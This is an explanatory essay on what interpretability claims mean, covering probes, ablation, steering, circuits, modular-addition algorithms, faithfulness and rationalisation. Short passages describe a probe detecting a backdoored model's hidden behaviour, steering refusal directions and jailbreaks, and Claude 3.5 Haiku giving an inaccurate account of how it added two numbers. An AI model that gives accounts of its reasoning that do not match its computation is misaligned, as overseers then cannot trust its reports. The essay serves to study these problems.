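# What counts as a meaningful interpretability claim: mechanistic explanation, rationalisation and control

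## What is being claimed when someone says how a model works?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained model and why the model produces its outputs. It exists because engineers write only the training procedure, which then adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over a very large number of examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Testing the finished model gives only limited evidence of what it learned, because two networks can give the same answers to every test question while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

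Interpretability researchers look inside the network and report that a certain layer "represents" a concept, that a group of components "computes" something, or that some part "causes" a behaviour. These claims vary widely in strength, but their wording often makes the differences hard to see.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. The model first converts each token of the text into a long list of numbers and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chat models, each layer has two parts. An attention module, which consists of several attention heads, moves information from one position in the text to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately.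 Both parts add their results to the list they received. Leaving out some rescaling, the state after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The state at any depth therefore equals the original input numbers plus everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input its activations. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the activations at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

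Anyone who has the weights can repeat every multiplication in this process, but doing so would still leave things unexplained. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a model simulatable, the strictest sense of transparent, if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A model with seven billion weights needs roughly seven billion multiplications for each token, which would take some 220 years at one per second. Someone who finished would have the model's output but could not say which parts of the calculation had mattered to it, or what a reworded request would have produced, without starting again.

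In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined their work by comparing it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code (quoted in *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 history of the field's vocabulary). A compiled program contains everything it needs to run, but it has lost the names and comments that told readers what each part was for. A model's individual neurons are poor substitutes for named variables because many respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

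### Tools and terms

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, they might record a layer's activations on thousands of words, label each word as a noun or a verb, and fit a logistic regression to predict the label from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new words, the activations contain information that distinguishes nouns from verbs, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information.

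*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If a model continues the sequence A B C A B with C, and stops doing so when a particular attention head's output is set to zero, that head plays some part in the continuation.

*Activation patching* substitutes an activation where ablation deletes one. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies an activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. The usual measure is

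$$M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ is a score such as the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". A large difference means that the copied activation matters to what distinguishes the two prompts.

*Steering* means adding a chosen vector, called a direction, to a model's activations while it runs. Researchers commonly compute the vector by averaging the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that do not. They then multiply it by some strength and add it to the residual stream. For example, subtracting the average for curt replies from the average for polite ones gives a vector meant to make the model answer more politely.

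A *feature* is a direction, or a small subspace, that someone proposes as one unit of meaning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of an image model's curve detector, which responds to pictures containing curves. Some authors define the term more strictly than others. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, call any subspace a feature and rely on further evidence to establish what it means.

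A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. The best-known one continues the sequence A B C A B with C. In a small two-layer model, an attention head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C stores information about B. A head in the second layer, the induction head, matches the current token B to that information, attends to C and raises its probability. This account specifies the parts, the order in which they act and what the first passes to the second. Few claims about large models are this detailed, and even this behaviour has a more complicated basis in models with more layers.

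### Five claims about one refusal

Suppose a user asks a chat model for instructions for building a bomb, and the model replies that it cannot help. A researcher who investigates might come back with any of these:

1. Refusal can be read off this layer.
2. Changing this direction changes refusal.
3. This direction represents refusal.
4. These components are the refusal mechanism.
5. The model says it refused because the request was dangerous.

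A probe is enough to show that refusal can be read off a layer. Joshi and colleagues, who also use refusal as an example, write this claim as $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, meaning that knowing the representation $h$ changes the probability of a refusal $y$. This correlation could hold even if the layer played no role in refusing. The layer might encode the topic of the request, for instance. Models usually refuse requests about explosives, so a probe that actually detects explosives as a topic will predict refusals well.

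A correlation is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, which can be useful without an explanation of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. They built a direction from contrasting prompts, such as a pair in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. That direction separated the inputs that triggered the hidden behaviour from the rest with a score above 99%, where chance would give 50%.

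The claim "changing this direction changes refusal" adds cause and effect. The researcher has intervened, by steering or another method, and the model has refused more or less often. The result covers the prompts and edits that the researcher tried. Joshi and colleagues say that it does not by itself extend to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Barez and colleagues add that an edit may disturb several features at once, or affect the output through a pathway that does not correspond to any clean mechanism. An intervention that works reliably is only a control knob until researchers show that it acts through the model's own computation.

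To claim that the direction *represents* refusal is to claim that, when nobody is intervening on the model, the direction carries the information that a refusal is due and later layers use it as such. The direction might instead represent "this request is harmful" or an apologetic tone, and pushing on either could also produce more refusals. Researchers usually compute the direction by taking the average activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average on matched prompts that it answers. This method cannot distinguish between these interpretations unless the two sets of prompts differ only in whether the model refuses. Even if the direction does represent refusal, Barez and colleagues caution that a model may encode refusal across many layers and components, so a direction that steers it successfully may be one representation among several.

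Someone who says "these components are the refusal mechanism" is claiming that those parts, connected in a particular way, produce refusals, and that nothing else important does. They should be able to explain how the wording of the request leads to activity along the direction, and how that activity leads to the words "I can't help". Researchers test the claim in two ways. Ablating the components should abolish refusals if the components are necessary. Keeping only these components intact, while replacing the activity of all the others with values from a different input, should preserve refusals if the components are sufficient. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit rarely passes both tests while staying small, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so "a refusal mechanism" would often be the better phrase.

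The model's own statement rests on a sentence the model produced, while the other four claims rest on measurements of the activations or edits to them. When a user asks why the model refused, it computes next-token probabilities again, on a longer text, and the answer is a second output that itself needs explaining. Anyone can check that the model produced this answer, but that doesn't establish whether the answer accurately describes the computation that led to the refusal.

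When a model says it refused a request because the request was dangerous, that explanation may be true. Some researchers work on the hypothesis that a model, asked in the right way, has access to internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably recover. Barez and colleagues list this "privileged access" among the field's unproven assumptions. But training text contains many people who refuse to help with dangerous things and give the danger as their reason, so the model would be likely to give the same explanation whatever had caused the refusal. The explanation is a rationalisation if it makes the refusal look reasonable without describing what caused it.

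### Transparency, post-hoc explanation and a disputed word

This worry predates today's chat models. In 2016 Lipton observed that authors regularly called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he sorted the existing notions of interpretability into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns "how does the model work?" and can apply to the whole model, its individual parts or its training algorithm. Post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and includes verbal justifications, visualisations and comparisons with similar cases.

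Lipton thought post-hoc explanations can be informative. They are also the only kind people offer about themselves, since for all anyone knows, humans make decisions by one process and explain them by another. But he warned about explanations that their makers tune to satisfy an audience. In one system he discussed, a program chose actions in a game and a second model put its strategy into words. The second model learned by imitating human players' explanations, so its output could sound right without describing how the first program chose. He drew a parallel with admissions and hiring, where attributing decisions to a candidate's "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination.

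Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. Researchers were growing sceptical of these maps. The term's meaning has since drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four uses. The strictest covers only work that finds causal mechanisms among the network's intermediate states, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural. "Mechanistic" can mean any work from the community that formed around the term, many of whose members joined out of concern about the risks of AI, or it can mean interpretability research of any kind.

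In the community sense, "mechanistic" describes who wrote a paper rather than its methods, with some odd results. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing, which long predates the label, now often counts as mechanistic too. Others have tried to tighten the term again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restricts it to explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. Barez and colleagues require causal intervention on a model's internals, so a probe does not qualify until someone tests the direction it found by changing it.

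The word "mechanistic" in a title is therefore little help in working out which of the claims about refusal, or equivalent claims about another behaviour, a paper could support. Joshi and colleagues make the same complaint about "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit", each of which stands for different quantities in different papers. They want researchers to state exactly what quantity would answer their question before asking whether the evidence settles it. A researcher studying the refusing chat model may have a probe's accuracy, the results of ablation, patching and steering, or the model's own words, and needs to work out which claim each kind of evidence supports.

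## What makes an explanation mechanistic?

Biologists have long explained things by their mechanisms, and philosophers of science have studied what those explanations contain. We can use the philosophers' accounts as a standard for judging claims such as "these components are the refusal mechanism".

### Parts and what they do

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end state. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Organisation matters because diffusion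 only works if the cells are close together, and the steps have to happen in order.

A mechanistic explanation must say what the parts do as well as list them. Machamer and colleagues also hold that a complete description runs from start to finish without gaps. If a biologist draws A → B → C but cannot name the activity that leads from B to C, the explanation is incomplete. The account of induction heads in small models does well by this standard, whereas "layer 12 handles refusals" names an entity but leaves out its activity.

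Some verbs hide gaps in a mechanistic explanation. The philosopher Carl Craver warned in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006) that "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent" often stand for an activity that nobody has identified. These terms are harmless as placeholders for future work, but they give only an illusion of understanding when people forget that they are placeholders. All three verbs are common in interpretability research.

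### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A barometer predicts sunny weather without explaining it, and moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) built a theory of explanation on this kind of contrast. On his account, as Craver presents it, an explanation lets people work out how a system would behave under various interventions, and so answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and a deeper explanation lets them answer more of these questions.

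Craver illustrates the practical value of this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to get a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they kept following the same rule. They had learned a rule that worked but didn't understand what the trap did. A researcher who knows only that adding a certain vector makes a model refuse is in a similar position.

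Interventions also help decide which parts belong to a mechanism. Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposed a criterion called mutual manipulability, which *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on a philosophy blog, states as two conditions. The component must be part of the whole, and intervening to change the component must change what the whole does, and vice versa. If an attention head is part of the mechanism for refusal, ablating the head should alter refusals, and switching between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers should alter the head's activity. The second result is weak evidence on its own, because a dangerous request changes activations almost everywhere in the network.

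Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that the test is impossible to carry out, because an ideal intervention changes one variable independently of the other, and nobody can change a whole independently of its parts. For example, the obvious way to make a whole language model refuse a request is to change the prompt, but the prompt affects the behaviour through the model's parts. Other critics complained that the criterion confuses causing something with being part of it. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) defends the approach, arguing that these critics conflate separate questions. Experiments in both directions can still be good evidence that a part belongs to a mechanism, even if they do not define what it means to belong to one.

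### Mechanisms that could exist and mechanisms that do

In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations drew on laws of physics and chemistry, and scientists could use them to derive many electrical features of neurons in many species. Hodgkin and Huxley nevertheless insisted that they had not explained the impulse. Craver thinks they were right, because their model described the behaviour accurately but only sketched the mechanism, and later researchers had to find the details.

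He also distinguishes *how-possibly* models from *how-actually* models. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that would produce the behaviour if they existed, with only loose evidence that they do. A how-actually model describes the parts and activities that do produce it. His example is a slide rule, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales. It gives correct products because adding logarithms multiplies the numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. The slide rule is therefore at best a how-possibly model of human arithmetic, however accurate its answers. Most real proposals fall somewhere between the two kinds and fit the known constraints to varying degrees.

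In the neuroscientist David Marr's terms, the slide rule and the person agree at one level and differ at another. Marr's 1982 book on vision, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* applies to neural networks, separated three levels of analysis:

- The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and by what steps it gets from one to the other.
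- The implementation level covers how physical machinery carries out those steps.

Engineers know a neural network's implementation level almost completely, since it consists of matrix multiplications running on chips. Testing the model's behaviour reveals a good deal about the computational level. Interpretability researchers mostly lack an understanding of the algorithmic level in between.

### Addition on a circle

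The best-known case in which researchers recovered the algorithmic level involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to answer nearly all the remaining pairs correctly.

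Their explanation has three steps. First, the network turns each number into points on circles, as if it were setting the hand of a clock with 113 hours. For a whole number $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents the input $a$ by

$$\cos(w_k a), \quad \sin(w_k a),$$

and represents $b$ in the same way. It does this for only a few values of $k$, which the paper calls key frequencies. The main network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

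Second, the attention and MLP layers combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of the two angles. They do so by multiplying, according to the school identities

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b),$$

$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) + \cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b).$$

The remainder comes for free, because going once round the circle returns the hand to where it started.

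Third, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ a score by comparing its angle with that of the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. A single frequency separates the right answer poorly from some wrong answers. With $k=1$, for example, an answer off by one still scores 0.998. Adding up several frequencies fixes this, because the right answer scores 1 at every frequency while a wrong one scores well at some and badly at others. If the five key frequencies are weighted equally, the right answer totals 5 and an answer off by one totals about −2.

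Nanda and colleagues tested each stage. They broke the network's input representations down into waves of different frequencies and found that only a few had much weight. Most neurons in the MLP closely fitted sums of products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines in the scoring formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When they removed any one of the key frequencies from the output, performance got worse, but removing the other 51 did no harm.

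The fits show that the predicted quantities are present at each stage, and the ablations show that the output depends on them. Together they support a how-actually explanation better than either does alone. The second step is still the least well explained, since the paper showed that the neurons' activity matches a multiplication but did not derive in full how the layer's simple operations produce one. The setting was also unusually favourable, because the researchers knew the task exactly, had a mathematical theory of it, and could run every possible input.

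### The same answers from a different algorithm

Later in 2023 Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues published *The Clock and the Pizza*, named after two algorithms for modular addition. The Clock is the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found. Zhong and colleagues trained similar small networks to add modulo 59, and changed the attention module in some of them to give every position the same fixed weight. These altered networks also learned to add perfectly and placed the numbers on circles, but they used the Pizza algorithm.

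A network with fixed attention weights can easily average the two points. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the line between them, which works out as

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint therefore lies along the line at half the angle of the sum, on one side of the centre or the other. Doubling the angle gives the sum itself and removes the ambiguity about sides, since half a turn doubled is a full turn. The network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and its neurons can build absolute values without multiplying anything. The resulting score for a candidate $c$ is approximately

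$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. When $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is near the centre and that circle's frequency contributes almost nothing, so the network has to rely on circles where they are closer together.

Nobody could tell the two kinds of network apart from their answers alone, even with a complete list for all 3,481 pairs. The Clock would explain that list perfectly and still be false of the networks with fixed attention, so behaviour alone gives only a how-possibly account. In Marr's terms, the networks match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. The difference also matters to Woodward's kind of question. If a researcher removes every frequency but one and picks inputs almost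 opposite each other on that frequency's circle, then according to the formulas the Clock network's scores at that frequency stay as strong as for any other pair, while the Pizza network's fall almost to zero.

Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on the distance between inputs to tell their networks apart. It is visible in the output scores, so a finer record of behaviour did help. Craver argues more generally that the more finely scientists describe a phenomenon, the fewer models can reproduce it. But even the exact scores would not identify the mechanism, because a network that had stored every score in a table would reproduce them too. A researcher has to look inside the network or intervene to rule out such a table.

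### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi use these ideas to propose a definition for the field. They count an explanation as mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

*Model-level* means that the explanation concerns the neural network and not the software around it. If a chat assistant gets a sum right because its software passed the sum to a calculator, that explains the answer but falls outside mechanistic interpretability as they define it. They admit that this condition reflects the field's history more than any principle, and that it has a drawback, since people deal with whole systems and not bare networks.

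*Ontic* means that the explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. Their everyday example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. It gives causes in order, but the aether doesn't exist. They say that Varma and colleagues' 2023 explanation of why networks suddenly generalise also fails this test, because it relies on a hypothesised "efficiency" of competing circuits. That verdict is debatable, since researchers can measure the size of the weights a circuit needs.

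A *causal-mechanistic* explanation gives a continuous chain from cause to effect. This excludes correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, and a probe's accuracy is also correlational evidence. It also excludes explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood" or "this head is there to catch harmful requests", and explanations that only cite a law. The law that all metals expand when heated does not show how heating lengthens a rod. The mechanistic explanation is that heating makes the rod's atoms vibrate faster, which pushes them further apart.

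An explanation is *falsifiable* if it yields predictions that could fail. The claim that a model refuses whenever it judges refusal appropriate doesn't meet this condition if the refusal itself is the only sign of that judgement, because no experiment could count against it.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong about a particular network. For that, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* separates two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful*, over a given set of inputs, to the extent that

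$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i,$$

where $x_i$ is the model's activation at that layer and $s_i$ is the activation that the explanation predicts. Applied to one of the fixed-attention networks, the Clock is behaviourally faithful and explanatorily unfaithful, because it predicts products of sines and cosines where the network has an average. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the explanation by Nanda and colleagues as one that does match its model layer by layer. How close a match has to be is a choice that the definition leaves to the researcher.

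### Choosing between explanations

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same algorithmic task and explained what appeared to be the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from this case in *Evaluating Explanations*. For cases like it, they collect a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They define most of these virtues using probabilities, where $E$ is the explanation, $x_T$ is the data available when someone devised it, $x_I$ is later data and $B$ is background theory.

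| Virtue | What it requires | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the known data probable | $P(x_T \mid E)$ |
| Precision | It makes narrow predictions that exclude other results | expected $\log P(x_T \mid E)$ |
| Prior | It is plausible given background theory | $P(E \mid B)$ |
| Descriptiveness, power | It accounts for observations one at a time (power: on average, over possible data) | $\sum_i \log P(x_{T,i} \mid E)$ |
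| Co-explanation, unification | It connects observations to each other (unification: on average, over possible data) | $\log \frac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$ |
| Consistency | It contains no contradiction | no contradiction follows from $E$ |
| Simplicity | It needs few entities, a short description or a short program | count, length or complexity $k(E)$ |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new data | $P(x_I \mid E)$ |
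| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that tests could refute | none |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes to it only make it worse | local maximum of $\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$ |
| Nomologicity | It draws on general laws of neural networks | none |

They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important criteria for choosing between valid explanations. An explanation is easy to vary if its defenders can patch it whenever a result contradicts it, as astronomers once added epicycles to Ptolemy's planetary orbits. Work on circuits does well on the list's criteria of accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, because researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time and rarely ask how the circuits for related behaviours fit together.

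The virtues help to rank hypotheses, but it is less clear that they all favour true hypotheses about a trained network. Training rewards low error and, in some set-ups, small weights, and neither guarantees an algorithm that people find simple. Someone who saw only the networks' correct sums and preferred exact identities to rough approximations would choose the Clock for every network in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, and would be wrong about the ones with fixed attention. Fruitfulness is a better guide in this case, provided that the new data include interventions.

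### Several levels, and the use of philosophy

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* assumes that a network which generalises well contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to recover. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, dispute that there is a single correct decomposition. They point out that biological mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing, for example, is one step in a larger process, and is itself produced by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more mechanistic than the other, and which one scientists need depends on what they want to do.

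Modular addition suggests how far we should accept different explanations of the same network. One researcher may describe a Clock network by its trigonometric steps and another by its individual neurons, and both can be right. The Clock and the Pizza, however, are rival accounts at the same level, and a researcher's purposes cannot make the wrong one true of a given circuit. Realists and pragmatists disagree more broadly about whether usefulness could ever substitute for truth.

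Williams and colleagues also object to the habit of contrasting "mechanistic" research with "behavioural" research. Researchers study behaviour to identify what needs explaining, and careful researchers also look for the errors and edge cases that a particular algorithm would produce, such as the distance effect in the Pizza networks.

They also recommend separating a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*, since researchers use the word "feature" for both. The vehicle is the thing inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and the content is what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can discover what a model represents without discovering where it is represented, and vice versa.

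*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adopts the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for deciding what a model's activations represent. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and it must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property. In the addition network, for example, a researcher could replace the circle positions for 20 with those for 30 and check whether the network adds 30 instead.

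Philosophical criticism has changed some experiments. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". According to Williams and colleagues, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation, and intervened on the activations to test whether they guided the model's behaviour.

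The concept of deception still needs similar work. Most philosophers define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which excludes jokes, fiction and honest mistakes. A detector trained on false statements may therefore detect something other than deception. It also remains controversial whether language models have intentions.

### Would a faithful explanation just be the model?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raises a more basic objection to the common practice of fitting a simpler model to a complex one and presenting the simpler one as the explanation. An explanation that matched the original completely would be the original model, she argues, so nobody would need both. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the people affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs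 is one of them.

Rudin's example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS may depend non-linearly on age and criminal history. A linear model cannot capture that, so it could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. For high-stakes decisions, she recommended models simple enough to understand directly.

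The argument is strong against explanations that only imitate a model's outputs, and the Clock and the Pizza make it stronger, because an imitation could agree with the original in every case and still describe the wrong mechanism. But the same example also shows a weakness in the argument. Two different models can give identical answers, so complete faithfulness cannot mean matching outputs. If it means matching the mechanism, an explanation can omit a great deal and still be faithful.

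Craver argues that a description of every detail relevant to every aspect of a mechanism would be too unwieldy for prediction and control, and people would learn nothing from it. Good explanations leave out details that make no difference to the question being asked. People choose the question, but which details make a difference to it is a matter of fact. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 200,000 weights, but their explanation needs only five frequencies and a few identities. It preserves the causal relations needed to answer questions such as "what happens if we remove this frequency?" The formula misses about 5% of the variation in the output scores, so someone who needed the exact scores would have to run the network.

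Rudin's worry then becomes whether the omitted details matter, which researchers can sometimes measure in small networks. In a method called compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate highly, a researcher uses an explanation to prove a lower limit on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input proves a limit equal to the model's true accuracy, but it takes the most computation and requires no understanding. A good explanation shortens the proof without lowering the limit much. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof must be longer or the limit must be lower. Gross and colleagues found in 2024 that more faithful mechanistic explanations led to shorter proofs and tighter limits.

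Nobody yet knows how to get informative limits like these for much larger models. When researchers explain why a chat model refuses requests, their claim to have left out nothing important still rests on the prompts and interventions they happened to try. Rudin's remedy is also hard to apply here, because no one has built a model that writes as well as a chat model and is simple enough to read.

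## When is a model's account of its own reasoning a rationalisation?

A chat model's stated reason for refusing a request, such as that the request was dangerous, may be correct, or it may only be the reason people usually give. Psychologists found the same problem in people's explanations of their own behaviour decades ago.

### Sincere but mistaken explanations

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the researchers asked about it directly.

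The people in the stocking experiment had little reason to lie about their choices. Nisbett and Wilson think that people often explain their own behaviour using a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than a memory of what happened in their heads. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. On average, cues like this doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

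On this view, even a correct explanation may not come from introspection. Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of making a pendulum. Slightly less than a third later acknowledged the hint. But Maier also showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and they all credited that hint and denied that the real one had helped. The people who named the right hint may therefore have been guessing too.

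One way to check whether an account is a rationalisation is to see whether outsiders give the same one. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, and that participants in their experiments denied that this had influenced them. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that bystanders would make no difference. When outsiders give the same account as the person who acted, the account need not draw on inside information. Researchers could apply this check to a language model by asking a different model to explain the first model's answers and comparing the two explanations.

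Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments do not show how often everyday explanations are wrong. Psychologists have since disagreed about how widely Nisbett and Wilson's pessimistic conclusions apply, and some argue that verbal reports are useful data when combined with other evidence.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that researchers often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The shoppers' explanations were plausible but unfaithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg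 think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who don't understand the model can only judge whether an explanation sounds right, and people who do understand it wouldn't need one. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

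Researchers therefore need another test, and each available test relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumed two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The Clock and Pizza networks, which compute the same sums using different algorithms, are a counterexample. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

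Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Like Rudin, they expect any simplified explanation to be wrong about some inputs, but they conclude that a single counterexample proves little. It is more useful to know for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compared one model's explanation with an analysis of its activations. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens.

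Lindsey and colleagues found two routes working in parallel. One estimates the sum's approximate size, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other determines its last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95, and neither route involves carrying a 1. The researchers found the same features when they analysed the answer within the longer conversation that included the request for an explanation.

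They attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the method they learned at school. But it learned to add through small changes to its weights that made correct answers more likely. Nothing in training forces the model's explanation to match the method it uses. The model is in a similar position to Nisbett and Wilson's students, who knew what sort of reason people give for naming a detergent.

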